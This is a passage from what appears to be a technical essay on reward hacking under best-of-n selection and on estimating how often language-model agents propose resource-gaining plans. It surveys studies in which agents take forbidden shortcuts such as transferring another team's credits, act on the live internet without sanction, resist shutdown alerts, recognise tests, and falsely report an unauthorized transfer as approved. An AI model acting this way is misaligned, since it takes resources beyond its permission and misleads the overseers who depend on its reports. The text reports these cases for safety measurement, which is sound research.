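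For best-of-*n*, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the base is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 nats for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Earlier papers had treated this bound as the exact divergence, but the true value can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as *n* grows and best-of-*n* almost always returns the better answer, while the bound grows without limit. In the computation example, with each row of the original table counted as one plan, the divergence for best-of-1,000 is about 4.6 nats instead of 5.9. The bound is close to the true value when each output is so improbable that the *n* draws almost never repeat one, which is common with long texts.

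Training usually maximizes the score minus a constant *β* times the KL divergence, instead of setting a fixed limit on the divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the solution, which multiplies each plan's base probability by *e* raised to the power of its score divided by *β*, then rescales the results to sum to one. The size of a score therefore matters as well as its rank. Suppose every plan except the one-in-a-million plan scores zero. That plan's probability becomes 1% if it scores 9.2*β* and 99% if it scores 18.4*β*.

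Best-of-*n* and quantilization use only the ranking of plans, so it makes no difference how far a plan's score exceeds the runner-up's. As Wahi points out, overrating every output by the same amount doesn't harm best-of-*n*, because the order stays the same.

### When a few scores are wildly wrong

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the influence of very large scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treated a score as the sum of an output's true quality and an error, and asked whether a KL penalty keeps the error from dominating the score.

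The answer depends on whether the scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution whose average is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as you like.

The construction makes a few enormous scores slightly less rare. Suppose the chance that a plan scores above *t* is 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>, so that one plan in a million scores above 1,000. Raising the probability of those plans to 1% contributes at least 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the average score. This is the same change as before, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is again 0.08 nats. One plan in a trillion scores above a million. Raising the probability of those plans to one in 100,000 also contributes at least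 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Choosing even rarer plans with higher scores can make the divergence as small as you like without lowering the average score.

With a light tail this doesn't work. If the chance of a score above *t* is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, plans that score above 1,000 are so rare that raising their probability to 1% takes about 10 nats. Using plans with even higher scores still takes about 10 nats to add the same amount to the average.

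If the enormous scores are errors, a system can get a very high average score while nearly all its outputs stay the same and their true quality is no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues caution that this is one of many high-scoring solutions, and that the course of training determines which one a system finds. They add that a bounded score prevents the problem.

This problem can affect quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues also analysed a rule that keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the remaining outputs falls back to that of the base distribution. The ceiling *p*/*q* still holds, but it rises as *q* shrinks, so an owner who makes *q* very small accepts more risk of theft without any gain in quality.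 If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, as normally distributed errors do, average quality keeps improving as the threshold rises, provided true quality has no upper limit.

To see which case applied in practice, the researchers examined two reward models (models that learn to score outputs from human preferences), one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

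This is reassuring about two small, old models, but it is weaker evidence about other scores. Kwa and colleagues expected that later reward models might have heavy-tailed errors. They also thought that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. In the computation example, the errors are not independent of quality, because the score is wrong about one particular kind of plan.

### The shape of the curve as the number of draws grows

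In the example the share of runs that return the better algorithm rises until *n* is about 45 and then falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out when such a peak occurs. They replace each output's score by its percentile, *u*, so that a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1 and the winner of *n* draws has density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. As *n* grows, this density piles up near *u* = 1. What happens to true quality then depends on how quality varies with the percentile, and they distinguish four regimes:

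| Regime | Quality near the lowest scores | Quality near the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises with score | rises with score |
| Reward hacking | rises with score | falls with score |
| "Reward grokking" (worse at first, then better) | falls with score | rises with score |
| Immediate decline | falls with score | falls with score |

In their toy case, quality is proportional to *u*<sup>12</sup>(1 − *u*), which is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. Average quality under best-of-*n* is then proportional to *n*/((*n* + 12)(*n* + 13)). If the best possible output has quality 1, a single draw averages 0.19. The average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws, then drops to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000, which is much worse than no selection at all.

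The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state as a theorem that it turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the bottom half of a model's answers, ranked by score, are worthless, the next 40% are good, the next 9.99% are worthless and the top 0.01% are good. Best-of-*n* returns a good answer 40% of the time with one draw, 60% with three, 1% with 50 and 63% with 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion holds if quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the score increases, as in the toy case.

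An engineer who had stopped testing at 50 draws would have missed the recovery, and stopping early can also hide a decline. If plans involving theft scored highest but made up only one proposal in a million, best-of-1,000 would return one in about 0.1% of runs. A hundred test runs would probably include no theft, and the results would look like steady improvement.

To test the theory, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a small Pythia model. They used a reward model's scores as the true quality, then built a flawed score that agreed with them except at the top, where it ranked the summaries in reverse. As predicted, the true quality of the selected summary rose with *n* and then fell. They also tried *soft best-of-n*, which draws *n* candidates and picks one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. Even when the flawed score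 was wrong about only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-*n* from about 50 draws onwards.

In a more realistic experiment, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, AlpacaRM, whose scores they treated as true quality. The training sets had between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in half the conditions 25% of the labels were noisy. Each reward model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as *n* grew, and they could recover the peak by adjusting *n* or the softness of the selection. In others, the reward model's scores matched AlpacaRM's so poorly that the best choice was not to select at all. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an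 earlier result with the same level of noise, in which best-of-*n* got worse beyond 16 draws.

These methods need some measure of true quality to find the peak. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger but more expensive judge once, to calibrate the setting. That works for summaries, but a sample of only a few hundred plans from the computation example might contain no thefts, and the calibrated number of draws would then be higher than the owner should want.

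### A robot that chooses among motions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested best-of-*n* on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces motions, proposed *n* short sequences of motions, with *n* from 1 to 75. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence over the next five steps and scored it half on safety and half on progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then chose again.

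The experimenters added errors to the simulator that did the scoring but not to the one that ran the robot. In one version, they added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In the others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran each of the 60 task cases ten times, and counted an episode as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without violating any safety constraint.

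Averaged over all the cases and all three kinds of error, more candidates still helped a little:

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, flawed scoring | 75 candidates, accurate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completions | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Episodes with a violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Because of the flawed score, the robot missed about half of the possible gain in safe completions and most of the possible gain in safety. The paper reports much worse results for some groups of tasks. With an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completions in the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at *n* = 30 to 70% at *n* = 75, and episodes with violations rose from 10% to 18%. But Khattar and colleagues say they picked out these groups after seeing the results. When they repeated this comparison with 18 runs per case, safe completions still fell, from 77% to 64%, while a similar decline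 in an obstacle-avoidance group became weaker. The declines show that additional candidates can do harm in particular tasks, but the pooled figures are a better guide to results across the whole set.

A stricter rule, applied to saved decisions, discarded every motion the flawed simulator predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest. It still chose an unsafe motion at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 decisions with 75 candidates. Part of this increase may come from difficult decisions missing from the first count, which excluded 268 decisions where none of the five candidates looked safe. The two other kinds of error had no such exclusions, and the number of unsafe motions that the simulator had predicted to be safe still rose, from 17 to 50 for one and from 16 to 42 for the other. A filter can't remove these motions if it relies on the same predictions that made them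 look safe.

The robot draws *n* = 75 motions for each choice and makes a new choice every five steps. An episode can last 200 steps, so it can include up to 40 choices and 3,000 draws. If a dangerous motion that looks safe has probability *p* in each draw, the probability that the robot selects one is at most 75*p* per choice and 3,000*p* per episode.

Soft selection recovered some of the loss. With 75 candidates and an under-responsive simulated arm, it raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced episodes with violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With an over-responsive arm, safe completions rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. Both completion rates are slightly higher than the 49.8% reached with the accurate simulator when the robot always took the top candidate. This may be chance, or it may be that even an accurate prediction of the next five steps is an imperfect guide to a whole task. Soft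 selection helped little when the errors were in the positions of objects, and no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

### Penalizing unusual candidates

Another remedy lowers the scores of candidates that look unusual, assuming those scores are the least reliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its predictions tend to be poor on unfamiliar answers, so their method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each candidate's score, then picks the candidate with the highest result.

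They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of reasoning problems, with up to 512 candidates per problem. They had trained the second network only on answers to problems from the first set, GSM8K. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512 candidates.

| Problems | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
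| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Selection by score alone did badly at 512 candidates, especially on BigBench-Hard, where accuracy fell to a tenth of its peak. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, but helped less on MATH-500.

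More surprisingly, the last column shows that on both sets of problems the second network had not seen in training, Yu and colleagues got better results by ignoring the score completely and choosing the most typical-looking answer. The reward model was a poor guide for those problems, and much of the method's success came from relying on it less. A better reward model might make the combination more worthwhile.

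The penalty directly affects the upper tail by lowering the scores of rare candidates that would otherwise end up there. In the computation example, it would probably lower the score of theft. It might also lower the score of the better algorithm, which is less common than scheduling and which a network trained on typical plans may rate as just as unusual as theft. Some thefts hardly look unusual. For example, a plan that sends half the jobs to another department's machines differs from ordinary scheduling by a few network addresses.

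## How to estimate how often a language model proposes resource-gaining plans

Best-of-ten returns theft in at most 10*p* of runs, but an owner can't use that ceiling without knowing *p*. With a language model, she can estimate *p* by drawing many plans and counting the thefts. Most of the work lies in deciding what to count and in judging how much a small count shows. For the system with the week-long computation, the procedure is:

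1. Write down what counts as taking resources the owner did not intend, including borderline cases. Have two people label the same few hundred plans separately. If they often disagree, rewrite the definition and try again with new plans.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings, using the ones the finished system will use.
3. Draw *n* plans, each from a fresh start. If the system will serve many users, use prompts in the proportions in which they will arrive.
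4. Label every plan without looking at its score.
5. Count the resource-gaining plans, *k*.
6. Report *k*, *n* and an interval for *p*, since *k*/*n* alone hides the uncertainty.

A common choice for the last step is the *Wilson interval*. Its 95% limits are

(*k* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/4)) / (*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>), with *z* = 1.96.

If 3 of 3,000 sampled plans involve theft, the estimate of *p* is 0.1%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.29%, so the owner knows *p* only to within a factor of about three in either direction.

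### Agreeing on what counts

When a kind of plan is rare, two raters can agree almost all the time without sharing a definition of it. If each labeled a random 1% of plans as theft, they would still agree on about 98% of plans. A better measure is how often they agree on plans that at least one of them flagged.

Agreement between judges can also be poor when cases are common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) had two language models judge the same answers for reasoning that favours things like evading shutdown. The judges agreed on 69% of answers on average, but only 55% for the version of the tested model with the highest rate of such reasoning. The main judge flagged 46% of that version's answers, so a second judge that labelled them at random would have agreed with it 46–54% of the time, depending on how often it flagged answers.

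The choice of definition can change the rate greatly. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had models administer a Linux machine and counted an action as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. It also sent the models an alert, with a valid code, telling them to abandon the current task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, arguing that they were attempts at manipulation. *SysAdmin* recorded these refusals in a separate category and reported a power-seeking rate of about 1% for the model. Another team might reasonably have counted the refusals as power-seeking. An owner who only wants to know how often a model steals machines would need a separate rate for that.

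A program can sometimes do the labelling by checking what changed on the machine. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses this method for tasks such as keeping a cloud service within its budget, where moving another team's credits without the finance department's approval counts as a case. The same changes always get the same label, but someone still has to decide which changes the program should check for.

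The sampling settings matter as much as the definition. Alparslan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so they got one answer per task. This is a sensible way to compare versions of a model, but it doesn't estimate *p*. In the computation example, greedy decoding would almost certainly produce the same scheduling plan every time and never the theft that makes up 0.1% of ordinary draws.

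### What a test with no thefts shows

If *n* independent draws include no theft, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which the chance of that result, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, is 5%. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is about ln(20)/*n*, or 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. The upper limit is therefore about 3% after 100 draws without theft and 0.3% after 1,000.

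A limit of 0.3% on *p* may be good enough for a system that draws one plan, but it is useless for best-of-1,000. If *p* is 0.3%, a thousand draws include at least one theft about 95% of the time.

| Test samples, none of them theft | Upper limit on *p* | Upper limit on best-of-1,000 runs that draw a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

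To show that best-of-*n* draws a theft in at most a small fraction *ε* of runs, the owner needs about 3*n*/*ε* samples with no thefts. If one test sample is a theft, the upper limit on the theft rate rises from 3 to about 4.7 divided by the number of samples, so she would need about 470,000 samples instead of 300,000. If she wanted the 1% limit to cover a hundred choices together, she would need 30 million samples with no thefts.

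She could instead run the complete best-of-1,000 system 300 times. This takes the same 300,000 draws but leaves only 300 selected plans to label. It also shows whether the score favours theft in practice. But it misses any thefts that lost to a higher-scoring plan, and those thefts might win if the scoring program changed.

### Extrapolating to rarer cases

The rule of three treats every draw alike. But a system with many users receives many different prompts, and a few of them may be far more likely than the rest to produce theft. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the differences between prompts to forecast risks across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. Their method has six steps:

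1. Collect test prompts, say 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the system will receive in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the *elicitation probability r*, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the behaviour. This can take hundreds of samples per prompt. If the behaviour is one exact string of text, the model's token probabilities give *r* directly.
3. Convert each *r* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *r*), which rises with *r*.
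4. Take the ten highest scores. Pair each with the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that scored at least as high, and fit a straight line by least squares.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of prompts expected in use, and read off the score.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, *r* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)). This is the forecast for the riskiest of the *N* prompts.

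The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail is approximately straight on this plot.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability *r* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between the two, −ln *r* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −ln *r* by another third. The forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt is then about 5% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

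Jones and colleagues also estimated the chance that at least one of *N* answers would show the behaviour, using measured probabilities for most prompts and forecasts for the riskiest. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky.

The forecasts had large errors. In the main experiments, which concerned instructions for making dangerous substances, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. It was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line fitted to only the top ten prompts.

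They also tested forecasts of power-seeking, self-preservation and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model its role), such as for assistants in sales or medicine, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between two actions in invented scenarios. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A choice between two offered actions is much easier to score than an open-ended plan, but it may not match what the model would do when it writes its own plan.

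The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and it depends heavily on which ten happen to rank highest. It doesn't help with the computation example, which has one fixed prompt and therefore one elicitation probability, *p*. For rare outputs, Jones and colleagues suggest *importance sampling*, which takes less computation than ordinary sampling. An engineer could draw plans from an altered model that often proposes theft, then weight each plan by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate would probably be too low if the altered model hardly ever proposed some of the original model's ways of stealing.

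### Measured rates

MACHIAVELLI (2023), an early benchmark of power-seeking by language models, had them play text-based games. As *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes it, the benchmark adds up an agent's physical energy, money, social influence and effect on other characters' well-being, then averages the total over several games. The result is an amount of power rather than the share of plans that gain it, and it can include money that players were meant to earn, so *p* can't be derived from it.

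InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, comes closer to measuring a rate. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a case of the behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues gave the tasks to versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive points in its training. The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, reached 46.1% during reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8%.

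With only 76 tasks, the interval around the final rate runs from 5% to 20%. The drop from the first version to the last is better established because both versions answered the same tasks. Between the two versions, the answers to 13 tasks stopped counting as cases and the answers to 3 began to. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the split would be this uneven about 2% of the time. But every task creates an occasion for one of these behaviours, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would propose them in ordinary work.

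The tasks in SysAdmin resemble ordinary work more closely. Azarm and colleagues gave seven models a total of 2,800 tasks, such as configuring a server or adding a user account. A judge model flagged 51 of them (1.8%) as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 (1.4%). After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but some of the actions flagged for Gemini models looked like confusion. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro often started on the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it. The average score was 0.87% for acquiring resources and 2.38% for unauthorized changes to the machine.

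The human reviewers agreed with the judge on every unflagged task they checked, and the researchers assumed that the judge was right about all 2,749 unflagged tasks. By the rule of three, if the reviewers had checked 300 of them, the judge could still have been wrong about up to 1% of the 2,749, or about 27 more cases.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases but only a fifth of the runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, so the upper limit on each model's rate is 1.8% if the runs were independent. Some of the shortcuts gain resources, such as moving another team's credits or using an account with a higher quota, but others, such as overriding a maintenance pause, don't necessarily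 do so. In 18 of the 86 cases, the instructions permitted the shortcut.

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) tested language models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their users do not share, in four realistic settings where they could gain resources or avoid shutdown. Baseline rates were near zero, and the highest was 3%, for one model in one setting.

Tests of cyber skills have found higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test, or 8.2%. At that rate, the chance that 16 independent runs include at least one such case is 1 − 0.918<sup>16</sup>, or about 75%. The Wilson interval for the rate is 4.5% to 14.4%, which puts the chance for 16 runs between 52% and 92%. Not every unsanctioned action gains resources. For example, an agent that contacts a stranger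 without permission may gain nothing.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) gives a very different figure for Anthropic's models, with three cases of unauthorized access to real organizations in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. But those cases occurred only because a configuration error gave the models internet access, whereas AISI had enabled it deliberately. Most of the runs probably offered no opportunity for unauthorized access. The rate at which a model takes such an opportunity is the number of cases divided by the number of runs that offered one.

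| Source | What counts as a case | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alparslan and colleagues | An answer with instrumental reasoning | 76 answers per version of one model | 11.8–46.1% |
| Azarm and colleagues | A power-seeking action confirmed by a person | 2,800 tasks, seven models | 1.4% |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Taking the shortcut | 1,680 runs, ten models | 5.1% |
| AISI | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 122 runs, seven models | 8.2% |

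All these rates come from tests. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the power to interrupt AI agents, points out that no real-world base rates exist for resistance to shutdown. An owner can use the same methods to estimate *p* for her own system, but she shouldn't take its value from the table.

### How training text changes the rate

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose such behaviour. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in how much text about AI was in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus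 synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

They then described situations to each model and had it choose between two actions. The bad action would serve many different goals, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents described situations like those in one set of questions, but not like those in a held-out set.

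| Training text | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so neither figure shows a strong preference. Removing discussion of AI helped more, but the filter also removed neutral discussion.

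Further training to behave as an assistant shrank the differences. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, though they did find lasting harm in some versions trained on the documents later. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

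These figures concern plans that someone else supplied, as did Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about tumours. To measure proposals, an experimenter would ask the same models to write their own plans and would then count how many gain resources.

Fine-tuning can undo the effect of such documents with very few examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. An engineer who has measured *p* should therefore measure it again after even a small round of fine-tuning. (How reinforcement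 learning changes coverage is a matter for the section on search and training.)

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 models on narrow sets of trivia or code made them much more harmful in general. Later corrective training partly or completely reversed this increase.

### How prompts and tools change the rate

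Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied the instructions and the environment while keeping the tasks the same, with 210 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
| Same, but the policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
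| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Most models that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first. In one task, a cloud service was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 transferred credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

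The experimenters then repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most cases. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, a clear statement of the limits in the prompt, and an approved way to report the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18. These samples are small, but they suggest that an estimate of *p* from tasks on which the official procedure always works could be far too low for a system that often gets stuck.

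The rate in SysAdmin also rose with the length of the task. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0% of tasks that took five or fewer. Harder tasks take more turns, and each turn is another opportunity to seek power, so the higher rate could come from the difficulty, the extra opportunities, or both.

The prompt matters too, though its effects are hard to predict. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues produced high rates of scheming by adding text designed to encourage independence and the pursuit of goals, but text taken from the prompts of real agent products rarely did so. In experiments described in *The Law of Stop*, moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt made models more likely to resist, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority. A designer who moves a safety instruction should therefore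 test the new prompt before assuming it lowers *p*.

### Correlated runs

The intervals above assume independent runs. In SysAdmin, a model completed ten tasks in each conversation, so the 2,800 tasks came from 280 conversations, and an odd idea in one task could carry over to the next. If results come in groups of *m*, and results in the same group have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be with independent results. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so 2,800 tasks give about the same precision as 1,000 independent ones.

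Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 19 points. But three tasks produced most of the shortcuts, so the researchers recalculated the difference many times, each time with a random selection of tasks. This widened the interval to 5 to 27 points.

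Pooling different models can be even more misleading. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI's 122 runs covered seven models, and that 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from one model, Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs with a recorded action. If each model had about 17 runs, the rate was about 50% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other six combined. Later agents could also reuse material that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs may not have been independent. The 75% chance for 16 runs therefore applies to independent runs with a similar mix of models, and would be far too low for 16 runs of Mythos 5.

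### Tests that a model recognizes

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes the test in 80% of runs and never steals in those, the measured rate will be a fifth of the rate in real use. Recognition can also raise the rate, because a model that believes it is playing a game may think its actions have no consequences. In the cases Anthropic reported, the models had been told they had no internet access and assumed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise.

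Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the models' visible text for signs of recognition. They found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, only one of which involved a shortcut, so excluding those runs would hardly change their result. But the search could not detect suspicions that a model never wrote down.

Realistic tests should reduce the problem, though they are harder to build. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of scheming in agents, GPT-4o makes up the output of every tool. This makes the test easy to repeat, but an implausible output could let the agent detect the test. An engineer who keeps records of real use can check for this error by sampling real plans and comparing the share that are resource-gaining with the share in the test.

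### Plans that are stated but not carried out

What a model writes about its plans can differ from what it does. Baines and colleagues found that the fine-tuning that reduced charter-following from 90% to 13% barely changed the model's answers in conversation, which still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often. In another experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the profitable option anyway. In the experiments with GPT-4.1, by contrast, the models' stated intentions and self-descriptions closely followed the changes in their behaviour. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does, unless someone has shown that the two agree for that model.

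Reports that models write afterwards can also be wrong. In one of the runs by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a Gemini model called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved". In another, a model changed the cost controls and then claimed it had left them alone. An engineer who counted cases from these reports would have missed both.

Whether the engineer should count written plans or completed actions depends on where the selection happens. If a system scores written plans and carries out the winner, she should count every plan that proposes theft when estimating *p*, including those that would fail, because the scoring program can choose any of them. If the model acts as it goes, she should count its actions, so she needs to record them as well as its words.

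## Whether plans that succeed at hard tasks are mostly resource-gaining

The base rate *p* is measured over every plan a system proposes, including those that would fail. This hardly matters on an easy task, because most proposals work. But nearly all proposals fail on a very hard task, and the few that work may be a quite different mixture from the proposals as a whole. If theft makes up 0.1% of proposals but 90% of the plans that would succeed, a system that searches until it finds a working plan will usually find theft.

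In late 2021 and early 2022, several researchers who study AI risk argued about whether hard tasks really have this effect.

### Ranking every plan to cure cancer

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) presents the argument as a dialogue, paraphrased from a real conversation with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He claims that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and *consequentialism* (choosing actions by predicting their results), and that most of them acquire resources in ways unfriendly to human values. He reasons that consequentialism takes few bits to specify, while human values are complicated and take many.

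A plan isn't resource-gaining if it only acquires resources that the task's owners meant the system to use, so the argument needs both claims. For example, a plan to raise a billion dollars in donations for clinical trials acquires resources, but the charity that asked for the plan might welcome it. If 90% of working plans acquired resources and 10% of those did so in ways nobody intended, only 9% of working plans would be resource-gaining.

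Wentworth's list leaves out who chooses the plans or carries them out. Suppose someone builds an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, and asks it how to cure cancer. Even if the oracle has no goals of its own, its answer comes from the same list. Wentworth concludes that the danger comes from the difficulty of the search, and that people who think only about AIs that act mistake its source. He suspects that many people imagine an oracle asked for a hundred plans would give about fifty reasonable ones.

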